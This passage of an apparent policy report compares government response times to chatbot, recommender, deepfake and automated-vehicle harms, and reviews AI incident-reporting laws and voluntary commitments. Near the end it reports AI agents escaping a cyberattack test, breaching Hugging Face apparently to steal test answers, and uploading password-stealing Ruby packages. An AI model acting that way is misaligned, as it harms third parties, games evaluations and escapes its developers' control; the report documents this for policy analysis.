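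Lawsuits, bad publicity and the prospect of legislation probably prompted some of these changes. The cause is clearer in Italy, where the Garante required specific changes before either chatbot could return.

### Chatbots and recommenders compared

Every lag in this table starts on 23 October 2024, when Setzer's case was in the national press.

| Response | Level | End date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
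| Texas: investigation of Character.AI and others | Formal inquiry | 12 December 2024 | 50 days |
| New York: first companion chatbot law | Law enacted | 9 May 2025 | 198 days |
| Australia: codes covering companion chatbots | Binding code registered | 9 September 2025 | 321 days |
| US: Federal Trade Commission's information orders | Formal inquiry | 11 September 2025 | 323 days |
| California: SB 243 | Law enacted | 13 October 2025 | 355 days |
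| New York: first companion chatbot law | Law in force | 5 November 2025 | 1 year |
| California: SB 243 | Law in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 year 2 months |
| Kentucky: lawsuit against Character.AI | Formal inquiry (lawsuit filed) | January 2026 | 1 year 3 months |
| Australia: codes covering companion chatbots | Binding code in force | 9 March 2026 | 1 year 4 months |
| Oregon and Washington: companion chatbot laws | Law enacted | March 2026 | 1 year 5 months |
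| Florida: lawsuit against OpenAI | Formal inquiry (lawsuit filed) | June 2026 | 1 year 8 months |
| Eight states: lawsuits against OpenAI | Formal inquiry (lawsuits filed) | 14 October 2026 | 2 years |
| New York: ban on unsafe features for children | Law enacted | 28 October 2026 | 2 years |
| US: federal chatbot law | Law enacted | None by 28 October 2026 (censored) | More than 2 years |
| Eight states: outcome of the OpenAI lawsuits | Sanction or order | None by 28 October 2026 (censored) | More than 2 years |

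The table omits the Italian orders, which came before the start date and concerned other products. It also leaves out the American states and the many countries that had passed no chatbot law.

Governments responded faster to chatbots than to recommender systems, measured from similar starting points. Each table counts from when the press first widely reported a child's death that the family blamed on the technology, a feed in the recommender table and a chatbot in this one. The earliest inquiry in each table came after two years and ten months for recommenders and 50 days for chatbots. New York passed a law on children's feeds after five years and five months, and one on companion chatbots after 198 days. However, the recommender count starts with a British case, Molly Russell's, which makes American governments look slow on recommenders.

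State attorneys general announced an inquiry 65 days after the American press report on Instagram's internal research, so measuring the recommender lags from that report removes most of the difference between recommenders and chatbots in the time to an inquiry. A difference remains in the time to a law, because New York's law on feeds still took two years and nine months.

The response to chatbots was also faster than the response to feeds if the lag starts with early press reports of any kind of harm. New York's chatbot law came two years and four months after the Vice article on Replika, while its law on feeds came six years and four months after the February 2018 reports on YouTube's recommendations.

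It is too early to compare how long sanctions take for chatbots and recommender systems. The first penalty in the recommender table took more than seven years, and the chatbot cases that followed Setzer's death have had only two years to produce one. Italy imposed its fines sooner, but those cases were about data protection, and a court overturned the ChatGPT fine.

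## Why some responses take weeks and others years

Adding deepfakes to the comparison of chatbots and recommender systems makes it possible to test some explanations for the differences in response time. The next table covers only American responses, so that differences between countries do not distort the comparison. Each column starts from the report that made the harm widely known in the United States: Cole's article, *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on Instagram, and the news of the Setzer lawsuit.

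| Response level | Sexual deepfakes (from 11 December 2017) | Recommender systems (from 14 September 2021) | Chatbots (from 23 October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inquiry | No reliable date | 65 days (state attorneys general, 18 November 2021) | 50 days (Texas, 12 December 2024) |
| Law enacted: a state | 1 year 3 months (Virginia, March 2019) | 2 years 9 months (New York, 20 June 2024) | 198 days (New York, 9 May 2025) |
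| Law enacted: Congress | 7 years 5 months (19 May 2025) | None by 1 January 2026 (more than 4 years 3 months) | None by 28 October 2026 (more than 2 years) |
| Sanction | 8 years 4 months (first conviction under the federal law, 7 April 2026) | 4 years 6 months (New Mexico, March 2026; Meta said it would appeal) | None recorded by 28 October 2026 (more than 2 years) |

The table leaves out every state that passed no law. It has no inquiry date for deepfakes because the earliest inquiries were probably police investigations of individuals, which are hard to trace. The 198-day lag applies only to companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five states with chatbot laws in 2025, including New Hampshire, Utah and Maine, so a broader definition might shorten it.

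The delay depends more on the level of response than on the type of harm. For recommender systems, the sanction took about 25 times as long as the inquiry. The slowest of the three state laws took about five times as long as the fastest.

### Focusing events

Political scientists often explain sudden government action with three "streams", an idea from a 1984 book by John Kingdon. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the problem stream as the recognition that something needs fixing, the policy stream as the development of workable proposals, and the politics stream as including elections, lobbying and the public mood. New policy becomes more likely when the three meet. A sudden and widely reported harm, called a focusing event, can push a problem onto the agenda.

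Thomas Birkland defined a "focusing event" more precisely: it is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of possible harm, and concentrated on a place or community, and policymakers and the public learn about it at almost the same time (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). Harms that build up slowly, such as a new disease, usually reach the policy agenda as statistics accumulate.

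The inquiries fit the idea that governments respond faster when a specific event draws attention to a harm. The Grok images appeared suddenly, and several governments acted within days. The harm from Instagram developed more slowly, but an inquiry began soon after Instagram's research leaked.

Public attention explains the timing of laws less well. The leak and the Setzer lawsuit both drew national attention, but New York took five times as long to pass a law after the leak as after the lawsuit. In March 2023 the press linked a Belgian man's suicide to a chatbot, but no American state passed a companion chatbot law for more than two years. DeLeo and colleagues note that single events rarely lead to new policy, and that repeated experience, including that of nearby governments, matters more. School shootings, for example, draw great attention but seldom change American policy, partly because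 each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

Events seem to matter most when a proposal is ready. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. California's SB 243 was already before the legislature when the Raines sued.

The explanation also becomes circular if researchers count an event as focusing only when a law follows, because the theory can then never be wrong. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper (Birkland, 2019), calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody knows until later how much influence one will have. Researchers would have to choose the events before checking whether laws followed, just as a study of response lags has to choose the harms before checking how governments responded.

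### Victims and identifiable companies

Birkland also points out that vivid images and sympathetic victims attract news coverage. Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions* reports chatbot bills in 33 states, most of them aimed at protecting children. State hearings also featured people who had come to rely on chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). But children were among the best-known victims of all three harms, so sympathy for them cannot explain why the lags differ.

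Perhaps governments act faster when everyone knows which company to blame. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka looked for patterns in who reacted to AI harms, using the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Its editors had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents as responses, but only five of those reports were the official replies the tag was meant for. The rest quoted companies' answers to private questions or described what victims, schools, police and legislators did. The tag is therefore a rough sign that somebody reacted, and most of the 48 incidents have no official company reply.

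| Who built and ran the system | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known company or person | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knows | 9.4% | 29% |

Calls for new law were strongest after incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues think people demanded legislation because they had nobody to hold responsible. Incidents did not lead to more accountability when a company could be identified.

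The main example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, which learned in October 2023 that fake nude images of its students had circulated. Parents organised meetings, and the police investigated but recovered no images. A 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, where two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate deepfakes. Congress passed a different bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, about 19 months after the school found out.

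The drop to 33% may be chance. If the 48 incidents were a random sample and the true share was 45%, the sample share could easily fall anywhere between 31% and 59%. The rise from 9.4% to 29% is too large to be chance, but it may be due to when tagging began. Editors started tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfake incidents became much more common, so recent harms were more likely to be tagged.

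Richards and colleagues tentatively suggest, from a handful of cases, that organisations get fuller responses than individuals. Microsoft opened an inquiry within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but published only a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users. They also found almost no responses when a government agency had deployed the system, even after wrongful arrests. An identifiable victim and a known developer were not enough to prompt a response in Chicago, where a man spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped a murder charge that relied on gunshot-detection software.

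### Agreement about the cause

Agreement about the cause of a harm does not explain why some responses are faster than others. Nobody seriously disputes that a fake nude image harms the person in it, but Congress took more than seven years to act on deepfakes. Researchers dispute how much a social media feed contributes to depression, and a chatbot's contribution to a suicide is no clearer. New York passed its chatbot law within 198 days, while the cause was still in dispute.

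Agreement about the harm might matter more for sanctions, because a regulator has to prove its case. The European Commission took two years to reach its first preliminary finding on TikTok's design. But its Grok case, which concerns a much more obvious harm, still had no final decision after ten months.

### Industry opposition and free-speech law

Sexual and election deepfakes use the same technology, but legislators have treated them differently. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counts 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes by 9 January 2026. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* counted 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026. By then, courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws.

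Opposition may be one reason for the difference. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* attributes the focus on sexual images to a political consensus that the abuse is widespread and that legislators can address it. A fake campaign advertisement is closer to political speech, which American courts protect strongly. Even among election bills, those that require a label have passed more consistently than bans, according to the legislative tracker DU CAID.

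Social media feeds are central to the business of some of the world's largest companies, and the industry has repeatedly gone to court to protect them. The trade group NetChoice sued California over its law on children's feeds in November 2024, according to Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again To Block Its Misguided ‘Social Media Addiction’* (2024). It sued New York on 13 November 2026 over mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the warnings as forcing websites to speak for the state. Such lawsuits usually come after a law is passed, so they can delay its enforcement but not its passage. Lobbying or the expectation of a lawsuit might delay passage.

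Chatbot laws met less resistance, partly because companies helped shape some of the bills. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also made an exception for child safety. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 14 states that passed companion chatbot or similar laws in 2026, eight controlled by Republicans and six by Democrats. This count is higher than the previous section's because it includes similar laws.

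Opposition best fits the delays in state laws, since the practice with the most powerful defenders took longest to regulate. It does not explain why states responded faster to chatbots than to deepfakes. That difference may come from when the count starts, because deepfakes were rare when Cole's article appeared, while millions of people were using chatbots by the time of the Setzer lawsuit. By then, legislators had also spent years working on social media regulation and could reuse those rules, which is one of the things Ambrose objects to.

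### How laws spread between states

States copy one another's bills, so a legislature that responds quickly may have had a text to borrow. ACLU and CNTR (2026) analysed 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, and described how legislators often borrow and refine language from other bills. Advocacy groups also write model bills, including one on chatbots that legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced, according to Bloomberg Government.

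DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether its neighbours had. Since then, it has been whether states controlled by the same party had. Adoption has also become faster in the past two decades, mainly for policies that no more than 20 states took up. Part of the difference in response time between chatbots and older harms may therefore have nothing to do with AI. The study does not establish what caused these patterns.

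Research on AI laws gives a mixed picture:

- Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found that from 2018 to 2022 states were more likely to adopt AI laws under Democratic control, and less likely when unemployment or inflation rose.
- Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states were the most active.
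- *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) found that wealth and professional legislatures predicted adoption and that being near an earlier adopter did not.

The chatbot laws of 2026 do not fit a simple party pattern. One possible reason is that early results are unreliable. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) re-ran the same model on 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted, adding one year of adoptions at a time. With fewer than about 20 adoptions, the estimated influence of neighbouring states varied widely and sometimes changed direction. Its statistical significance could change even later.

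By that standard it is too early to say what drives chatbot laws. Sexual deepfake laws are a better subject because nearly every state has one. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) reports that the first three states acted in 2019. Yet Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025) dates 82% of the 174 state laws passed since 2019 to 2024 and 2025. Most states therefore acted only after image generators had become common, when they also had other states' laws to copy.

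### What a statistical test would need

The standard tool is event history analysis, the same family of methods as the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The data would have one row for each harm, state and month, ending when the state passes a law or observation stops. A simple model is:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a(t) + b₁ × event + b₂ × victim + b₃ × agreement + b₄ × opposition

Here h is the probability that a state that has not yet passed a law does so that month, and a(t) lets this probability change with time since the start date. If b₁ is positive, focusing events are associated with shorter lags.

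Three harms are far too few to estimate four effects. Using all 50 states does not solve the problem, because scientists' agreement about a harm is the same in every state. A test would need dozens of harms, including ones no state acted on. Researchers would have to score the victims, the agreement and the opposition without knowing how governments responded, or hindsight would influence the scores. They would also have to allow for states copying one another. Mallinson and Jansa suggest "cure" models for policies that some states may never adopt, because ordinary models assume that every state eventually will.

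The closest existing data start with bills, so they would leave out harms that never led to one. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes a project that has classified 1,116 state AI bills from 2020 to 2025, 175 of which became law. The team is studying what predicts passage and how long it takes.

### Whether faster is better

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues against rushing to regulate chatbots. Legislators are copying measures that Ambrose considers failures on social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans. Ambrose argues that age checks make companies collect more personal data, and that the large number of state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and protects few children. Ambrose prefers parental controls and a setting that lets parents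 mark a device as a child's, but accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective regulation. Ambrose therefore objects mostly to the bills' contents, and legislators could pass the same age checks even if they took longer.

Some laws have been blocked or narrowed after passing. A federal judge blocked one of California's election deepfake laws, AB 2839, on 2 October 2024, about a month before the presidential election. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and, as Brennen describes, greatly narrowed it in 2026. Attention can also go to incidents that go viral but do little damage, and Abraham and colleagues want tools that flag them.

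These failures are weak evidence that quick responses are bad ones. AB 2839 came almost seven years after the press first reported on deepfakes, and the courts objected to it on free speech grounds. A late response can also be rushed. Australia's parliament passed its minimum age for social media eight days after receiving the bill, but almost six years after the Molly Russell story. Hung and colleagues warn that long gaps between proposal and enactment may force hurried action later.

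Delay can also harm people. The United States did not require approval of medicines before sale until a 1937 drug disaster had killed more than 100 people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Governments can sometimes act without a disaster, as when airline industry leaders campaigned for the federal aviation law of 1926. Waiting for better evidence can also fail when companies control that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites tobacco, where the suppression of independent research undermined state efforts to protect consumers.

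How quickly a government should act depends largely on which mistakes it can undo. Colorado could amend its law, though companies may already have spent money preparing for it, but nobody can undo a death. This favours early measures that are easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended, over a long wait or a hurried permanent law.

### Reporting more than the lag

A lag would be more informative if it were reported along with whether the response lasted and whether the harm decreased. DeLeo and colleagues point out that passing a law does not show that legislators learned anything from the harm, because many new laws only put more money into existing programmes.

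| Response | Lag | Did it survive? | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's block on Grok | 7 days, from 3 January 2026 | Lifted with conditions after about three weeks | Unclear, because X changed Grok's image tools in the same month |
| New York's first companion chatbot law | 198 days to enactment, from 23 October 2024 | In force since November 2025 | Unknown |
| Italy's fine against OpenAI | 593 days, from 20 March 2023 | Annulled in March 2026 | Unknown |
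| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 7 years 5 months to enactment, from 11 December 2017 | In force, with one conviction by April 2026 | Unknown |

Whether a law has survived a court challenge needs to be recorded with a date, because the answer can change. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues Ohio Over Its Social Media Law* (2024) reported that a judge temporarily blocked Ohio's law in January 2024. An appeals court sided with the state in June 2026, so a study that ended in 2025 would have recorded that law as a failure. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts about such lawsuits, Masnick and Gellis attribute the appeals court's decision to moral panic.

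Finding out whether a harm decreased is harder. Nine states' companion chatbot laws take effect in 2027, so researchers could measure harmful conversations beforehand and then compare those states with states that have no such law. But a company may change its chatbot for the whole country. The harm would then decrease equally everywhere, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the laws had no effect.

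## Binding and voluntary rules compared

Binding rules that give an authority powers and require companies to report to it may help it act sooner when a harm appears. But a legislature has to create those powers first, which can take years. If the powers already exist when an accident or scandal occurs, a lag counted from that event leaves out the time spent creating them.

The FCC's robocall ruling and Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT came from authorities that already had the power to act. There are more such cases involving automated vehicles, and they are fairly easy to date because regulators keep public records of permits, investigations and recalls.

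### Automated vehicles

California passed a law on automated vehicles in September 2012, when hardly any were on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules for testing took effect two years later, and its rules for driverless cars followed in April 2018. Companies need a permit from the DMV. Since June 2021, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.

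On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

The DMV said the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended before the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October, and acted within 11 days of seeing it. Cruise said it had played the whole video on 3 October. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play it in full over a poor internet connection, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

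The table counts each lag from the event that prompted the response.

| Event | Response | Level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona, 18 March 2018 | Governor suspends Uber's testing, 26 March 2018 | Interim measure | 8 days |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | DMV suspends permits, 24 October 2023 | Interim measure | 22 days |
| The same crash | NHTSA and Cruise agree a $1.5 million penalty, 30 September 2024 | Sanction or order | 364 days |
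| Waymo robotaxi passes a stopped school bus in Atlanta, late September 2025 | NHTSA opens an inquiry, 17 October 2025 | Formal inquiry | Less than a month |
| The same event | Waymo files a recall, December 2025 | Recall during an inquiry | About 11 weeks |
| Tesla on Autopilot hits a fire engine in California, 22 January 2018 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into such crashes, 13 August 2021 | Formal inquiry | 3 years 7 months |
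| The same crash | Tesla recalls about two million cars, 12 December 2023 | Recall during an inquiry | 5 years 11 months |

The table leaves out crashes and traffic violations that regulators knew about and left alone, so it cannot give a typical lag.

The Waymo recall is hard to assign to a single response level. NHTSA did not order it, but American law requires a manufacturer to recall a vehicle once it finds a safety defect, and an inquiry was already open. Failure-First puts the lag at 65 days, presumably because it uses a different pair of dates. The recall was a software update, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo began changing the software.

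The Tesla lag depends heavily on the start date. A driver using Autopilot died in Florida on 7 May 2016, and NHTSA opened an inquiry 52 days later. It closed that inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. The inquiry in the table came after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped, and led to a recall after two years and four months. NHTSA closed that inquiry in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked.

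All of these companies faced binding rules, so being bound by rules cannot alone explain why one response took three weeks and another almost six years. What the regulator has to prove seems to matter more. The DMV can suspend a permit at once if it considers a company's cars unsafe, and the company can challenge the decision afterwards. NHTSA does not license cars before sale. To force a recall, it has to show that a design has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. That is harder with Autopilot because a human driver is supposed to be watching the road and may share the blame.

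The DMV is also slow when it has to prove its case first. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and it reached a decision three years and five months later, in December 2025.

### What mandatory crash reports contributed

Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so the agency did not get the most important fact on time despite the reporting duty. The duty did make the omission punishable. Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in addition to the $1.5 million penalty.

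The reports did not alert NHTSA to the Waymo case either. The federal order did not require a report because the robotaxi drove past a school bus without crashing. NHTSA opened its inquiry after seeing press coverage of a video.

Companies can also report late. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, when the order required them within one to five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection.

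Arizona offers some evidence that a government can act quickly without mandatory reports. In 2018 the state had deliberately light rules for automated vehicles, yet the governor suspended Uber's testing within eight days of a fatal crash, after police had released video of it. Mandatory reports probably matter more for less dramatic events, such as a series of minor collisions that looks worrying only when they are counted together.

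A regulator with strong powers may not need to use them. On 17 August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed. This was formally a request, but the DMV controlled Cruise's permits.

### Incident-reporting duties for AI

Legislators have begun to create similar duties for other AI systems. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety equipment. The supplier must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU consumer or rights law. The first report can be incomplete. Until the supplier has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a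 way that could hide the cause.

Article 73 also requires the national authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. Together, this deadline and the company's reporting deadline allow at most 22 days between a company learning of an ordinary serious incident and an official measure, or 17 days if someone died. California also took 22 days to suspend Cruise. However, "appropriate measures" is a broad term, so an authority could meet the deadline without issuing an order.

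Almost none of this has any practical effect yet, because the EU postponed its high-risk requirements in July 2026, six days before they were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moves them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. It did not change the date of Article 73, so the reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. On the most natural reading, no system yet counts as high-risk, so nobody has a duty to report under Article 73.

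Many systems will be exempt from the rules even after those dates. A company that sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the postponement did not affect it. It has applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no exact deadline. The limits of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, also listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, come from a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,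 Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the states deliberately coordinated the laws.

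| Rule | Who has to report | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | August 2025; penalties possible from August 2026 |
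| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | 2027 or 2028 |

In early December 2026, two of these duties had practical force: California's, and the EU's for general-purpose models. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does not make clear which date applies to incident reports. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only Illinois requires audits.

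### How long the duties took to create

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Eight members of Congress had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect three months later (Governor of California, 2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor did not sign it until 19 December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, or 16 December, according to KPMG. Illinois followed in July 2026.

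Legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent disasters that have not happened, so there is no obvious date from which to measure the delay. The next table counts from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which puts the binding and voluntary rules on the same scale. These figures are not response lags, because a product launch is not a harm. The date suits the EU's duties for general-purpose models especially well, since legislators added them to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

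| Rule | Kind | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, first seven companies | Voluntary | 21 July 2023 | 233 days |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | 21 May 2024 | 1 year 6 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | Binding, without penalties | 2 August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| SB 53 in force | Binding | 1 January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
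| EU can fine developers of general-purpose models | Binding | 2 August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| RAISE Act due to take effect | Binding | 1 January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |

The table leaves out the many countries that have no such rule. It also leaves out the United States at the federal level, where proposed bills have not become law.

The EU's high-risk requirements are taking even longer. If the new dates hold, the first of them will apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Passing the law took just over three of those years. Much of the later delay happened because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending regulation. Guidance on Article 73 was also late. The Commission was due to issue it by 2 August 2025 but was still taking comments on a draft that November.

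Postponing the requirements took 250 days, less time than creating them. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The approaching deadline probably sped this up, because companies would otherwise have had to comply in August.

### The Hugging Face breach

The new duties had their first serious test in the summer of 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, groups of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision) got onto the internet. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI acknowledged its part days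 later, according to KQED.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office but had no duty to report it in California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, 25 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, an official from the governor's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three, including the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, require physical harm to have already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company can easily decide that an incident doesn't meet that threshold.

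The European duty to report was not much clearer. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm to property, which lawyers generally take to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a company. LawAI also points out that the Act applies to models on the EU market, while the main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to a public library of software written in the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords.

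The vehicle rules avoid most of these problems because a collision is easy to recognise. LawAI wants California to similarly require reports of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. The governor has since ordered officials to recommend a new definition, and the attorney general has announced an investigation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but he has an obvious interest in that conclusion and nobody can test it now.

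It is also unclear whether the report to the AI Office led to faster action. Soares notes that on 30 July a European trade group for small technology companies described Europe's response as "silence". The Commission's power to fine OpenAI began three days later. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes confidential technical discussions with companies as the first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Outsiders cannot date such discussions, so they could not distinguish a regulator that intervened within a day from one that did nothing.

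California's law creates a similar difficulty for researchers because the public sees only an annual summary of the incident reports, whereas the DMV publishes each collision report. A duty to report can therefore help officials notice a harm sooner without making their response easier to measure.

Compliance is also hard to check. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. On 10 February 2026, 40 days after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a new coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

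### Voluntary commitments

The White House announced its first voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, 78 days after the vice president met the heads of leading AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect the files that contain a trained model (its "weights"), help people recognise AI-made content, and report publicly on what their models can do.

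At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025.

Governments could obtain these promises within months partly because they did not have to agree on penalties, prove a legal basis or survive a court challenge. A company that breaks a promise risks bad publicity, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as deception. The promises themselves specify no fine or enforcer. The administration that obtained the White House promises left office 18 months later.

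Two studies have scored the results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so a low score, or even a zero, on the promise to protect their models may mean only that they said little. This objection is weaker for promises to publish something, because failing to publish breaks the promise.

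By December 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 companies with a published framework, while 20 had signed the Seoul promise. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months, and missed that deadline. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger risk management, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are demanding, and a company could keep its Seoul promise without meeting most of them, so the study is better evidence about the quality of the frameworks than about whether companies kept their promises.

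The public learned far more about the Hugging Face breach from voluntary disclosure than it would have under California's law. But OpenAI chose what outsiders could examine. The investigators had access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, according to Mission Local. A regulator with the power to demand documents would not have to accept these limits.

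Even legislators who favour binding rules sought a voluntary agreement when they wanted quick action. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September 2026, 50 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. Two of the three had written their states' frontier AI laws.

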